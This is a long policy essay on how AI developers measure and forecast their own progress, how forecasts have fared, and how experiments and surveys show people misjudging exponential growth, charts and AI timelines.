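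According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic based the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages. Outsiders can examine and debate Epoch's scale, but they can't repeat the rating without those records. Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky, according to Business Today.

OpenAI had announced eleven days earlier that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that completes clearly specified research tasks under human direction, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI set the goal, defined the term and took the measurements itself.

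In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of an agent's running time as one workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that runs for eight hours and fails adds as much to the figure as one that succeeds.

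OpenAI's data on success are more useful, but an AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and the company excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. This is consistent with the system working like an intern under direction, but it is weak support for the claim that the system can handle tasks that take a few days.

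Companies have a fair reason to keep the underlying records private, since competitors could learn from them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes sharing the most sensitive measures only with selected parties, such as governments or outside auditors. An independent party could then check the numbers, though the public would have to trust that party.

### The charge that warnings serve the speaker

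In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes the rules, or the regulator, to suit itself. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a rush of state laws that he said was harming start-ups. The following month, after Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude in a spying campaign, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said people were using dubious studies to scare the public so that regulation would wipe out open-source models.

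Other critics see such warnings as marketing, because calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, which may attract customers and investors. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* described the Anthropic Institute as partly "a positioning play". The Straits Times' *Anthropic says AI systems moving towards building themselves* reported on the automation index and mentioned that Anthropic was likely to sell shares to the public later in 2026.

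Different evidence bears on the accusation that developers want publicity and the accusation that they want regulatory capture. Only capture requires rules, and those rules must burden a company's rivals more than the company itself.

Mandatory testing could have that effect even if nobody intended it. If it cost each developer $10 million a year, that would be 2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.02% for one that earns $50 billion. Frazier (2026) makes a milder version of Sacks's argument in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*. He thinks policymakers should listen to Amodei, but sceptically, because Amodei has "significant skin in the game", and he warns that high compliance costs can favour incumbents. Amodei answers that the laws in California and New York protect companies with less than $500 million in revenue. According to Frazier, start-ups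 dispute that this spares them the burden.

One defence of Amodei is that he has said much the same thing for years. Frazier recounts that he left OpenAI because he feared it did not take the dangers seriously enough, so he can't have invented his concerns to sell shares in 2026. But he could be sincere and still be mistaken. Anthropic has also built its brand on being the responsible developer, so warning of the dangers has long suited both its convictions and its commercial interests, and we can't tell from his consistency which matters more.

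Anthropic has also changed its policy advice. It supported transparency laws in 2025, and by mid-2026 it wanted binding rules. The Collingridge dilemma is a good reason for the change, but a critic could reply that the company asked for strict rules only once it could afford to comply with them.

A developer's support for rules that would bind it is better evidence of sincerity than its statements alone, though how much better depends on the rule. Disclosure laws require little new of Anthropic, which had already published a safety policy. A government power to block releases could greatly reduce its revenue, which depends on new models, and Amodei wants safeguards against officials using that power to reward political favourites. A company that only wanted publicity would have little reason to ask for such a power.

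It does less to rule out regulatory capture, because the same power would apply to competitors, and Anthropic may expect to pass tests that they would fail. The policy framework that accompanied Amodei's essay recommends that government and industry develop some safeguards jointly, which would give companies influence over the details. Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, which would hold back foreign rivals regardless of the controls' effect on security.

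OpenAI says that companies should have to track their progress toward recursive self-improvement publicly. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for mandatory safety rules as well as a voluntary slowdown. It therefore seems unlikely that Anthropic is trying to capture regulation at OpenAI's expense, since OpenAI would probably object. The two companies could still share an interest in keeping newcomers out.

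AI companies sometimes publish unflattering figures about themselves. Anthropic reported that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. OpenAI disclosed that after it restricted its Astra models in August, other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so total use barely fell in the workloads it examined.

Outside evaluation is a stronger safeguard when the evaluator can disagree in public. Anthropic argued in a risk report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the report and publicly called the evidence inadequate, because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with coarse answer options and had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted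 it because METR's own tests and the lack of public reports of such automation supported it.

The criticism seems to have had some effect. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which accounts for the changes METR expected Anthropic to make, no longer objects to how the company presents the evidence.

The episode also complicates the charge that developers exaggerate. A developer has a reason to play up what its model can do before a share sale, but to play it down in a risk report, because a more capable model calls for stricter precautions. A legislator should therefore consider a document's purpose before deciding whether to adjust its numbers up or down.

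Anthropic now plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its employees', according to Ghaffary. The evaluators could check the automation index against the records it is based on. The public may not learn what they find, since Anthropic removed a lot of evidence from METR's October assessment. The arrangement is also voluntary, so the company can end it.

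### How the forecasts have turned out

Anyone can check a dated forecast once its date has passed, without access to a company's records. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By the end of that period, in September, this had not happened across the industry. Eight months later Anthropic put the share in its own codebase at over 80%, although a headline in The Decoder said over 90%. Amodei was wrong about the date but, at least at his own company, he was much closer to the truth than someone who had dismissed the idea.

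His forecast about jobs is harder to judge. In May 2025 he warned that within five years AI could wipe out half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20%. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* reports hardly any sign of this in US employment data a year later. Recent graduates had slightly higher unemployment than workers in general, but that began in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. In August 2026 the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement.

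*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, depicted AI taking over programming in early 2027 and far surpassing humans by the end of that year. Not all of the authors had 2027 as their median forecast, and Kokotajlo's own median was 2028. When they graded their predictions for 2025, they found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, automated programming would arrive 35 months after publication instead of 23, in March 2028 instead of March 2027. During 2025 they had moved their own forecasts to later dates, and in April 2026 they moved them earlier again.

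Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, have also pushed back their date for the first general AI system. In December 2024 their median forecast was about 2031, and in July 2026 it was October 2032. The forecast date was a little over six years away both times, even though models had improved greatly in between.

Sceptics have also made forecasts with specific dates. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan, who had given ChatGPT a D on one of his exams, bet that no AI would get As on five out of six of his exams by January 2029. GPT-4 got its first A that March. In 2022 a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal results in July 2025.

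The table also lists several company forecasts. In October 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave dates for the research intern and its fully fledged successor. In May 2026, Clark gave Axios his forecast of a model that can build its own successor.

| Forecast | Made | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | March 2025 | Missed; over 80% at Anthropic in May 2026 |
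| Amodei: half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go within five years | May 2025 | Unresolved until 2030 |
| *AI 2027*: AI takes over programming in early 2027 | April 2025 | Unresolved; 2025 progress at about 65% of the predicted pace |
| Altman: research intern by September 2026 | October 2025 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| Altman: automated AI researcher by March 2028 | October 2025 | Unresolved |
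| Clark: over 60% chance that AI can train its successor by the end of 2028 | May 2026 | Unresolved |
| Anthropic: tasks that take people days could come into range in 2026 | June 2026 | Met at 50% success, on METR's reported result for GPT-6 Astra |
| Metaculus median: first general AI system in about 2031 | December 2024 | Unresolved; median now later |
| Caplan: no AI gets As on five of six exams by January 2029 | January 2023 | Progress overtook it; first A within three months |
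| Superforecasters: 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2022 | Progress overtook it in July 2025 |

These forecasts are well known rather than randomly sampled, so counting hits and misses would be a poor way to judge who forecasts best. Those that have come true so far, or that progress has outpaced, are mostly about performance on defined tasks. The forecasts about jobs and about AI that builds its successor have the largest consequences for policy, but they remain unresolved, and success in forecasting task performance is only modest evidence for them.

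### False alarms, missed alarms and trust

When a forecast has a date, it is easy to tell if it was wrong. Anyone who remembered Amodei's claim about code could see in September 2025 that it had failed, and might reasonably have given his next forecast less weight. But the size of the error matters more to a legislature than whether the forecast came true on time. If a bill needs two years to take effect, a forecast that comes true a year late would still have been a good reason to start work on it.

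Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, blames false alarms for some of the resistance to regulation. He writes that when worries about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, some of the least sensible voices came to dominate and demanded extreme action without evidence to justify it, making a backlash inevitable. This is his impression, and his own warnings competed with theirs. By early 2025 political attention had moved towards AI's benefits, but competition with China, a new US administration and commercial interests could also explain the shift.

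People who wrongly offer reassurance lose credibility, but usually less visibly, because few people look up an old prediction that nothing much would happen. Caplan's prediction is an exception because he made a public bet. Sceptics therefore probably suffer less for being wrong than people who warn too early, which gives a cautious expert a reason to stay quiet. Repeated errors on both sides may also persuade listeners that nobody can predict AI progress, and a legislator who believes that can easily justify waiting.

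There is little direct evidence on whether the public believes what AI companies say about the pace of progress, because pollsters more often ask whether people trust the companies to behave well. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 59% of US adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. But someone who thinks a developer is reckless may be more likely to believe its warnings that its product is dangerous, while doubting its assurances that the danger is under control.

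Amodei thinks the public has understood the warnings and worries about AI because it correctly sees the risks as real. He rejects the view, which he says is popular in the industry, that AI has a public relations problem. The polls can't show whether he is right, since people can worry about AI without having heard of Anthropic. His message has had a mixed reception among politicians. After Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax", Ghaffary reports.

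## Experiments on how people judge exponential growth, charts and uncertainty

Most people underestimate how large a number becomes when it keeps doubling, so even a legislator who trusts a forecast can misjudge it. Psychologists have studied this error, called exponential growth bias, for half a century. During the coronavirus pandemic, several teams also tested whether correcting it changes the policies people support. Their experiments are the closest available test of the assumption that ignorance of AI's pace holds back regulation.

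### The pollution index

Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of exponential growth*, showed people a pollution index with values of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years and asked them to estimate, without calculating, its value five years later. The index grows by a factor of e, about 2.72, each year, so the tenth value is e^10, or about 22,000. Nine in ten people guessed less than half that.

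Wagenaar and Timmers described the error with a formula in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978). When a series grows as e^(bx), people continue it as if each step multiplied the last value by αe^(βb). Here α is 1 or slightly more, and β, the share of the growth rate that people take into account, is typically below 0.2. In the pollution example, b is 1. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, a person would multiply by about 1.22 each year and get from 148 to only about 400 in five years. A straight line through the last two values, which ignores the acceleration completely, would reach 613.

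Some low answers may be sensible, because pollution can't rise by 172% a year for long, and a person who expects governments to step in should answer well below 22,000. But researchers also find the bias with debts and savings, where a contract can fix the growth rate, so that explanation doesn't work there.

Mathematical training does not reliably prevent people from misjudging exponential growth. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) cites studies that found the bias even among people with more mathematical training or experience of growth processes, and even when researchers paid for correct answers. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022), 521 people extended trends in scatterplots, and those who knew more mathematics showed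 less bias. In the Lithuanian experiment reported in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, people with a better mathematical education did no better than others at first, but learned more from a short lesson. An economist on a committee's staff may therefore need such a lesson as much as anyone else, and may learn more from it.

People also tend not to notice when they misjudge exponential growth. Cordes, Foltice and Langer found in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (2019) that participants strongly overestimated their own accuracy, even with incentives to be accurate. A calculator can correct arithmetic mistakes but not a misunderstanding of how the quantity grows, and a legislator with that misunderstanding is unlikely to ask for help.

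Wagenaar and Timmers found that seeing more points of a series did not help people extend it. Adding models to METR's time-horizon chart can therefore make the trend more certain without making it easier to extrapolate. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, however, people made much smaller errors when a series was inverted so that its values fell instead of rising, and about a quarter of those who saw numbers got the answer right. A falling series may be easier because it can only approach zero. If the price of having AI do a fixed task falls by a constant percentage, quoting the price might work better than quoting a rising score.

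### Correcting the bias during the pandemic

Lammers and colleagues ran three online studies in the second half of March 2020, when US coronavirus cases were doubling about every three days. They recruited Americans through Amazon's MTurk, a website that pays people for small tasks.

In a study by Lammers and colleagues, participants guessed the total number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and underestimated the growth by 45.7%. So they thought the epidemic was growing at a steady pace, not that it was small. Someone could likewise overestimate what today's AI models do and still underestimate how fast they are improving. Conservatives underestimated the growth in cases more than liberals did. Lammers and colleagues connect this with President Trump's remarks playing down the virus, but their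 survey can't show that the remarks caused it.

Another study tested a three-sentence correction, which warned that many people wrongly assume a constant pace and said that US cases kept doubling every three days. People who read it made less biased guesses than a control group and supported social distancing more (P = 0.019, meaning that a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if the text had no effect). However, the control group was not told the doubling time. People who read the correction may have become more supportive because that fact was alarming, not because they understood exponential growth better.

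The remaining study avoids this problem. All participants read the current number of cases and the doubling time, then predicted the total 15 days later. The experimental group first wrote down estimates for four intermediate dates, three days apart, so that each step was one doubling. Their final estimates were 173% higher than the control group's, and they were more supportive of social distancing and a lockdown (P = 0.024). A statistical analysis linked the extra support to the higher estimates, but it can't rule out that people were more supportive because writing down rising numbers frightened them.

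This is good evidence that understanding growth can change policy views, but not of how much, because the article doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the increase in support. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* (Jäckle and Ettensperger, 2021) gives both for a replication with 124 German students. The students read that the United States had about 25,000 confirmed infections on 22 March and 50,000 three days later, and estimated the number on 9 April without a calculator. Half of them were also advised to double the number every three days and had spaces to write the intermediate results.

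Constant doubling gives 1.6 million. The students who received the advice gave estimates that were on average 142% higher than those of the other students, and their approval of contact restrictions was about 0.8 points higher on a ten-point scale. The two groups did not differ significantly in their approval of restaurant closures, compulsory masks or part-remote schooling.

Jäckle and Ettensperger suggest that contact restrictions had the most obvious connection to the spread of the virus, but the result could also be luck. Their two tests of approval for contact restrictions gave P values of 0.037 and 0.013, and a common correction for testing four outcomes requires a value below 0.0125. They also reanalysed the data of Lammers and colleagues and concluded that perhaps 10–15% of the MTurk participants had answered carelessly or at random, which pushed the estimates upwards. Together, the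 two papers suggest that step-by-step doubling improves people's arithmetic a lot and modestly increases their support for closely related policies.

Changing the wording may achieve some of this without an exercise. Schonger and Sele, in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (2020), described a country with 974 cases. After 30 days it would have about a million cases if they grew 26% a day, but about 13,000 if restrictions cut growth to 9%. Most people greatly underestimated the number of cases avoided, though less so when growth was expressed in doubling times instead of growth rates. When asked how much time the restrictions would gain before the country reached a million cases, participants gave a median answer of about 50 days, which was correct.

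Communicators can describe AI progress in the same way. Five doublings would raise a time horizon from 5 hours to 160, about a month of full-time work. That takes 35 months if the doubling time is seven months and 20 months if it is four. "Fifteen months sooner" is easier to compare with a legislative calendar than a difference between two growth factors.

### Linear and logarithmic charts

On a chart with a linear scale, equal distances represent equal amounts, and a quantity that keeps doubling curves steeply upwards. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal multiples, so 10 is as far from 100 as 100 is from 1,000, and steady doubling appears as a straight line. Specialists often prefer the logarithmic scale because a change in the growth rate shows up as a bend in the line.

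Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, showed 2,074 US residents the same data on coronavirus deaths, on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. They asked in which of two six-day periods deaths had risen more, asked a similar question about an invented infection, and had people predict total coronavirus deaths a week later. The percentages below follow from their regression results.

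| Result | Linear scale | Logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Correct about US deaths | 84% | 41% |
| Correct about the invented infection | 92% | 10% |
| Prediction accurate | 41% | 30% |
| Prediction unreasonable | 53% | 64% |

People shown the logarithmic chart did far worse than chance on the question about the invented infection. Many probably assumed that the most people had died where the line rose most steeply.

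Romano and colleagues also conclude that the scale changes policy preferences, but their evidence is weak. In a simple comparison, the two groups did not differ detectably on closing businesses, when to reopen them, wearing masks or paying a tax for masks. Differences appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other answers, including how worried people were and whether they had read the chart correctly.

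That adjustment is risky because the chart could affect those answers. The 41% who read the logarithmic chart correctly are probably better at mathematics than the 84% who read the linear one correctly, so comparing them loses the benefit of random assignment. The adjusted results are also mixed, since people shown the linear chart wanted businesses to stay closed about two weeks longer but were less supportive of closing them at all.

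Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020), in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*, gave 2,500 Canadians a linear chart, a logarithmic chart or no chart in early April 2020. The three groups gave nearly the same answers about staying at home and about when people would return to work. More than half of respondents gave the stay-at-home instruction the maximum score of 10, so a chart had little room to increase support. Canadians had also seen many such charts by then. Most people have probably not seen a chart of AI time horizons, so a first look might affect them more. But general support for regulating AI is also high, so a chart would again have limited room to increase it.

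Romano and colleagues recommend linear charts for the general public, but another experiment found that people predict growth more accurately with a logarithmic scale. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people extended a series of epidemic curves. They underestimated growth most when the scale was linear and the epidemic was well advanced, while their predictions on a logarithmic scale were close to correct. Ciccione and colleagues also found less bias with a logarithmic scale, and with data that had no random scatter.

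The type of growth may explain the disagreement. By the time of Romano and colleagues' study, US deaths were no longer doubling every few days. They rose from 39,014 to 54,256 in the following week, a doubling time of about 15 days. The statistical model used to judge predictions also extends the latest trend in a straight line. People could therefore do well by extending the line on the linear chart. If growth had stayed exponential, this would have worked on the logarithmic chart instead.

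METR's time horizons have so far grown roughly exponentially, so a logarithmic chart is probably better than a linear one for predicting next year's horizon. It is worse for showing how much has already changed, because the step from 4 minutes to 8 looks as large as the step from 8 hours to 16. A briefing could show both charts, or give the numbers in a sentence instead.

### Ranges and trust

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) found that admitting uncertainty about a figure only slightly reduced people's trust in the figure and its source, although scientists sometimes worry that it will lose them the public's trust. Its five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, had 5,780 participants, who read about topics such as immigration and global warming. Some saw a figure on its own, while others also saw a numerical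 range or a verbal statement that the figure was uncertain. Participants noticed the uncertainty, and their trust fell mostly when it was expressed in words.

The experiments by van der Bles and colleagues are a reason to give METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as "between 5 and 66 hours" instead of "about 12 hours, though this is very uncertain". But the top of that range is 13 times the bottom, which makes it much wider than the range around an official migration figure, and people may lose more trust as a result. The experiments also concerned facts, not forecasts. Jäckle and Ettensperger recall that in Germany's pandemic debates, people dismissed scientists' projections as scaremongering and took admissions of uncertainty to mean that the scientists were guessing. And because van der Bles and colleagues studied trust, we can't tell from their results whether a range makes people less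 willing to support action.

Exponential growth bias hides uncertainty as well as growth. If time horizons doubled every three to seven months, they would grow between 11-fold and 256-fold in two years. A listener who takes only a fifth of the growth rate into account, as in the pollution experiments, would picture growth of between 1.6-fold and 3-fold. She would think the low and high forecasts nearly agree, even though she heard the range of doubling times correctly. Telling her the projected growth over two years would help more than telling her the doubling times.

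### From infections to AI

None of these experiments showed people a chart of AI progress. Menon and Zhang varied the date of a forecast in their texts on job losses, but not how well people understood growth. Applying the pandemic results to AI therefore assumes that people would react to longer time horizons much as they did to more infections. There are several reasons to doubt this.

Infections can be counted, so 32 times as many cases means roughly 32 times as many people who may need a hospital bed. AI capability has no agreed unit, and a model with a time horizon 32 times as long is not 32 times as useful or dangerous. If people did the step-by-step exercise with time horizons, they might stop underestimating the trend but start overestimating what the models can do.

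Exponential growth may also slow, as it did for COVID-19 cases in 2020. Assuming constant doubling, the United States was correctly calculated to reach 1.6 million confirmed cases by 9 April, but it did not reach one million until late April. Growth slowed partly because people stayed at home, and a forecast that people act on should turn out too high. AI progress, however, could slow for reasons unrelated to policy, such as a shortage of chips or money. The people who had shown legislators the curve would then look wrong, and they could not credit a law for the slowdown.

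Lammers and colleagues think their correction worked where earlier ones had failed because the virus was a personal threat and constantly in the news. Their participants could also see how staying at home would slow infections. It is less obvious how an annual audit of a frontier developer would protect anyone from AI systems with longer time horizons. If Jäckle and Ettensperger are right that the connection between a policy and the threat matters, a message about AI's pace would raise support more for a policy with a clear purpose, such as testing models for hacking ability before release, than for regulation in general.

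Almost everyone agrees that more infections are bad, but more capable AI may also mean better medicines and cheaper services. People who understood the pace better might therefore disagree about policy, with some wanting stricter rules and others wanting less government interference. If these shifts cancelled out, an experiment that reported only average support could find no effect even though many participants had changed their minds. Researchers could usefully test this by randomly assigning people to see the AI trend as a linear chart, a logarithmic chart or a step-by-step exercise, or to see nothing, and then asking what they expect models to be able to do, whether they welcome it, and which specific laws they support. They should also repeat the questions a few weeks later, which neither Lammers and colleagues nor Jäckle and Ettensperger did.

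## Surveys of what the public expects from AI and when

The pandemic experiments tested whether people can follow a number that keeps doubling. A spring 2026 survey posed a similar problem about AI. It asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public how long METR's time horizon would be at the end of the year, and when it would reach a full working day.

### Agreement about 2026, disagreement about later

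The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the answers to a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The survey is part of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which questions scientists, economists, industry leaders and policy researchers about AI every month. The questions were about the 80% time horizon, for which the record was then 1.5 hours.

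The first two columns of figures below are the groups' median forecasts. The last two extend each group's forecast for 2026, first at the same doubling time and then in a straight line.

| Group | 80% horizon at end of 2026 | 8-hour horizon: forecast | If doubling continued | In a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 2027 | 2028 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 2027 | 2028 |
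| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 2027 | 2029 |

The public expected the horizon to double in a little over eight months, almost as fast as the experts did, but then to take a decade to grow by another five hours. Exponential growth bias can't fully explain the slower long-term forecast, because even someone who ignored the acceleration completely would have answered 2029. Either people expected progress to slow sharply, or they answered the two questions without comparing them. The second seems more likely, since a person who knows the current figure can add a little to it for December but has no similar reference point for a distant date. The medians may also come from different people, so they don't prove that any individual was inconsistent.

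The panel's public members are not typical either. Most were unusually engaged participants in earlier research, and the institute reweights their answers to match the US population. People who never volunteer for forecasting studies may have vaguer ideas about dates, or none.

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its log with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and less than half an hour below the other two medians.

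The institute also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

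The experts' 2050 date for AGI assumes that AGI will be built at all, a condition that the headline "Experts expect AGI by 2050" would omit. Combining their answers on whether and when AGI will be built gives about a 40% chance by 2050, and the chance passes 50% only in the late 2050s. The experts were also very uncertain about the date. If AGI is built, they gave a 25% chance that it arrives before 2039 and a 25% chance that it arrives after 2065.

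The public expects AI to have a smaller effect than experts do, and to have it later. The panel used the Technological Richter Scale, on which credit cards rank at level 7 and electricity at level 8. The public's average forecast for AI's level in 2040 was 7.25, compared with 8.06 for the experts. The public was also less hopeful, with 42.0% expecting AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. But experts differ from the public in many other ways, such as education and job security, so we can't infer from these results whether learning the experts' timelines would make people more hopeful or more afraid.

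### Experts are an imperfect yardstick

Experts have also underestimated the pace of AI progress, so the gap between the public's 2037 and the experts' 2030 is not a reliable measure of the public's error. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts made in November and December 2025 for the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

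The test set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. Four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems between them, so the number of problems that at least one model could solve grew by less than the jump from one to five implies. The benchmark's problems also change over time, so a later model could score lower. Still, the institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. It had found the same error in earlier forecasts by both experts and superforecasters on three older benchmarks.

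The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked predictions that 169 people had made in 2022 on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The questions covered nuclear war, climate change and pandemics as well as AI. Despite their good forecasting records, superforecasters did about as well overall as subject experts.

Long-range forecasts of AGI may be poor for a different reason. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a "moving horizon" in past predictions, which tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when people made them. The dataset is small, but the panel's forecast of 2050, 24 years away, fits the pattern. Errors in benchmark forecasts, at least, have mostly been in one direction, so the public's forecast of 2037 probably differs more from the truth than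 from the experts' forecast.

### What Swedes expect, and who expects it

The Swedish survey mentioned earlier, *When Will AI Transform Society?*, sampled the population at random instead of recruiting volunteers. The sociologists who ran it invited 4,046 adults between June and October 2024, first online and then by post, and 25.4% replied. People interested in AI may have been more likely to reply. The table gives the share of respondents who expected each development at all and the share who expected it within ten years.

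| Development | Expected at all | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 82.6% | 57.3% |
| Major increase in unemployment | 40.9% | 27.8% |
| Major improvement in living standards | 40.3% | 20.2% |
| Major deterioration of democracy | 38.7% | 27.8% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 33.9% | 9.5% |
| Computers or robots doing all jobs as well as humans | 28.4% | 13.1% |

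The sociologists use the last of these as their measure of AGI, and their summary places it more than 20 years away. But in their data, nearly half of the people who expected AGI thought it would arrive within ten years, and fewer than one in five of them chose "more than 20 years". The main division was between people who expected AGI fairly soon and the 71.6% who did not think it would ever arrive. Telling people in the second group that AGI may arrive in 2030 instead of 2045 will probably not achieve much, because they don't expect it at all.

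More respondents expected uncontrollable superintelligence than expected AI to match humans at every job. The two answers are compatible, since a machine could escape human control while still being bad at some jobs, such as plumbing. But the result suggests that many respondents were not thinking of AI progress as a sequence of abilities.

A statistical method that groups people with similar answers produced three types. Optimists (46.7%) expected medical advances and, mostly, higher living standards, and only 11% of them expected uncontrollable superintelligence. Ambivalent respondents (42.2%) also expected medical advances, but 65% of them expected uncontrollable superintelligence and 70% expected mass unemployment. Sceptics (11.2%) expected little change of any kind. The odds of being an optimist rather than a sceptic were 2.6 times as high for people with higher education and 2.8 times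 as high for people who rated their knowledge of AI highly.

However, education was almost unrelated to when people expected these things. Older people tended to give earlier dates for unemployment and superintelligence. Those who claimed more knowledge of AI gave slightly later dates for superintelligence. This is weak evidence against the idea that people who learn about AI will automatically expect superintelligence sooner, because the correlation was only 0.14, people rated their own knowledge, and those who expected no superintelligence gave no date.

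### How the question changes the answer

The Swedish figure for AGI would probably have been higher with different wording. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median date for an even chance of machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, but it was 2116 when the question was about automating every occupation. The Swedish question was also about jobs, and the sociologists think this may have made their respondents more sceptical.

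Researchers' answers had shown the same problem before. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) discusses an earlier survey with 352 responses, in which two questions meant to be logically equivalent produced medians of 45 and 120 years. Since a change of wording moved the specialists' median forecast by 75 years, the public's dates can't be very firm.

Surveys that leave terms undefined can get inconsistent answers. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* reports a 2023 US survey in which the median respondent expected the first AGI in two years but the first human-level AI in five, though specialists often use the two terms for much the same thing. The median forecast for superintelligence was also five years, so the typical respondent expected AI to reach human level and far surpass it at about the same time. Many respondents had probably never heard of AGI and guessed.

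These medians also exclude everyone who answered "never", while the Swedish percentages include them. This can make Americans seem to expect AGI almost at once and Swedes hardly at all, even before accounting for differences in wording or nationality. A few dates far in the future can also distort the mean. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked members of the public to predict the public's own forecast of when AI would have subjective experience, and their median answer was 2050 but the mean was 2118.

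Some respondents have no opinion until a pollster asks for one. When a survey let Americans say they were not sure whether AI could ever be sentient, 38.0% did. The Swedish questionnaire offered only "will" and "will not". For each item, 77 to 89 people gave no usable answer, and others with no opinion presumably picked one of the options. Some of the 71.6% who "never" expect AGI may not have known.

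Survey results differ again when people are given ready-made scenarios. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) described three levels that AI could reach by the end of 2030 and asked people to divide 100% among them. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of the jobs that take such a person five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses humans at most mental and physical work.

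| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The public thought rapid progress slightly more likely than the economists did. It gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined 59% chance, so it thought AI would more likely than not be doing five-day software jobs by 2030. A few months later, the public on the forecasting panel put reliable eight-hour tasks in 2037. The two surveys questioned different people, and the scenarios also covered robots and creative work, so a respondent could choose one without accepting every detail. But sampling alone doesn't easily explain why the public expected the shorter tasks seven years later than the longer ones. The scenarios may have made this much progress seem normal, and people who expected less than the slow scenario had no option that matched their view.

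Karger and colleagues' public sample was also unusual. Its 401 members were recruited online and received $30 or $40 for a survey that took eight hours on average across all participants. They had far more time to think, and more background information, than someone answering a telephone poll.

Both surveys also asked respondents to predict the verdict of an expert panel, and answers to such questions are easy to misreport. Suppose a respondent is sure that a quarter of experts will call progress rapid whatever happens. If she is asked what share of the panel will say "rapid", she should answer 25%, even if she thinks rapid progress is impossible. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its account of an earlier result after readers objected to how it had handled such a question.

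### Who thinks AI is developing too fast

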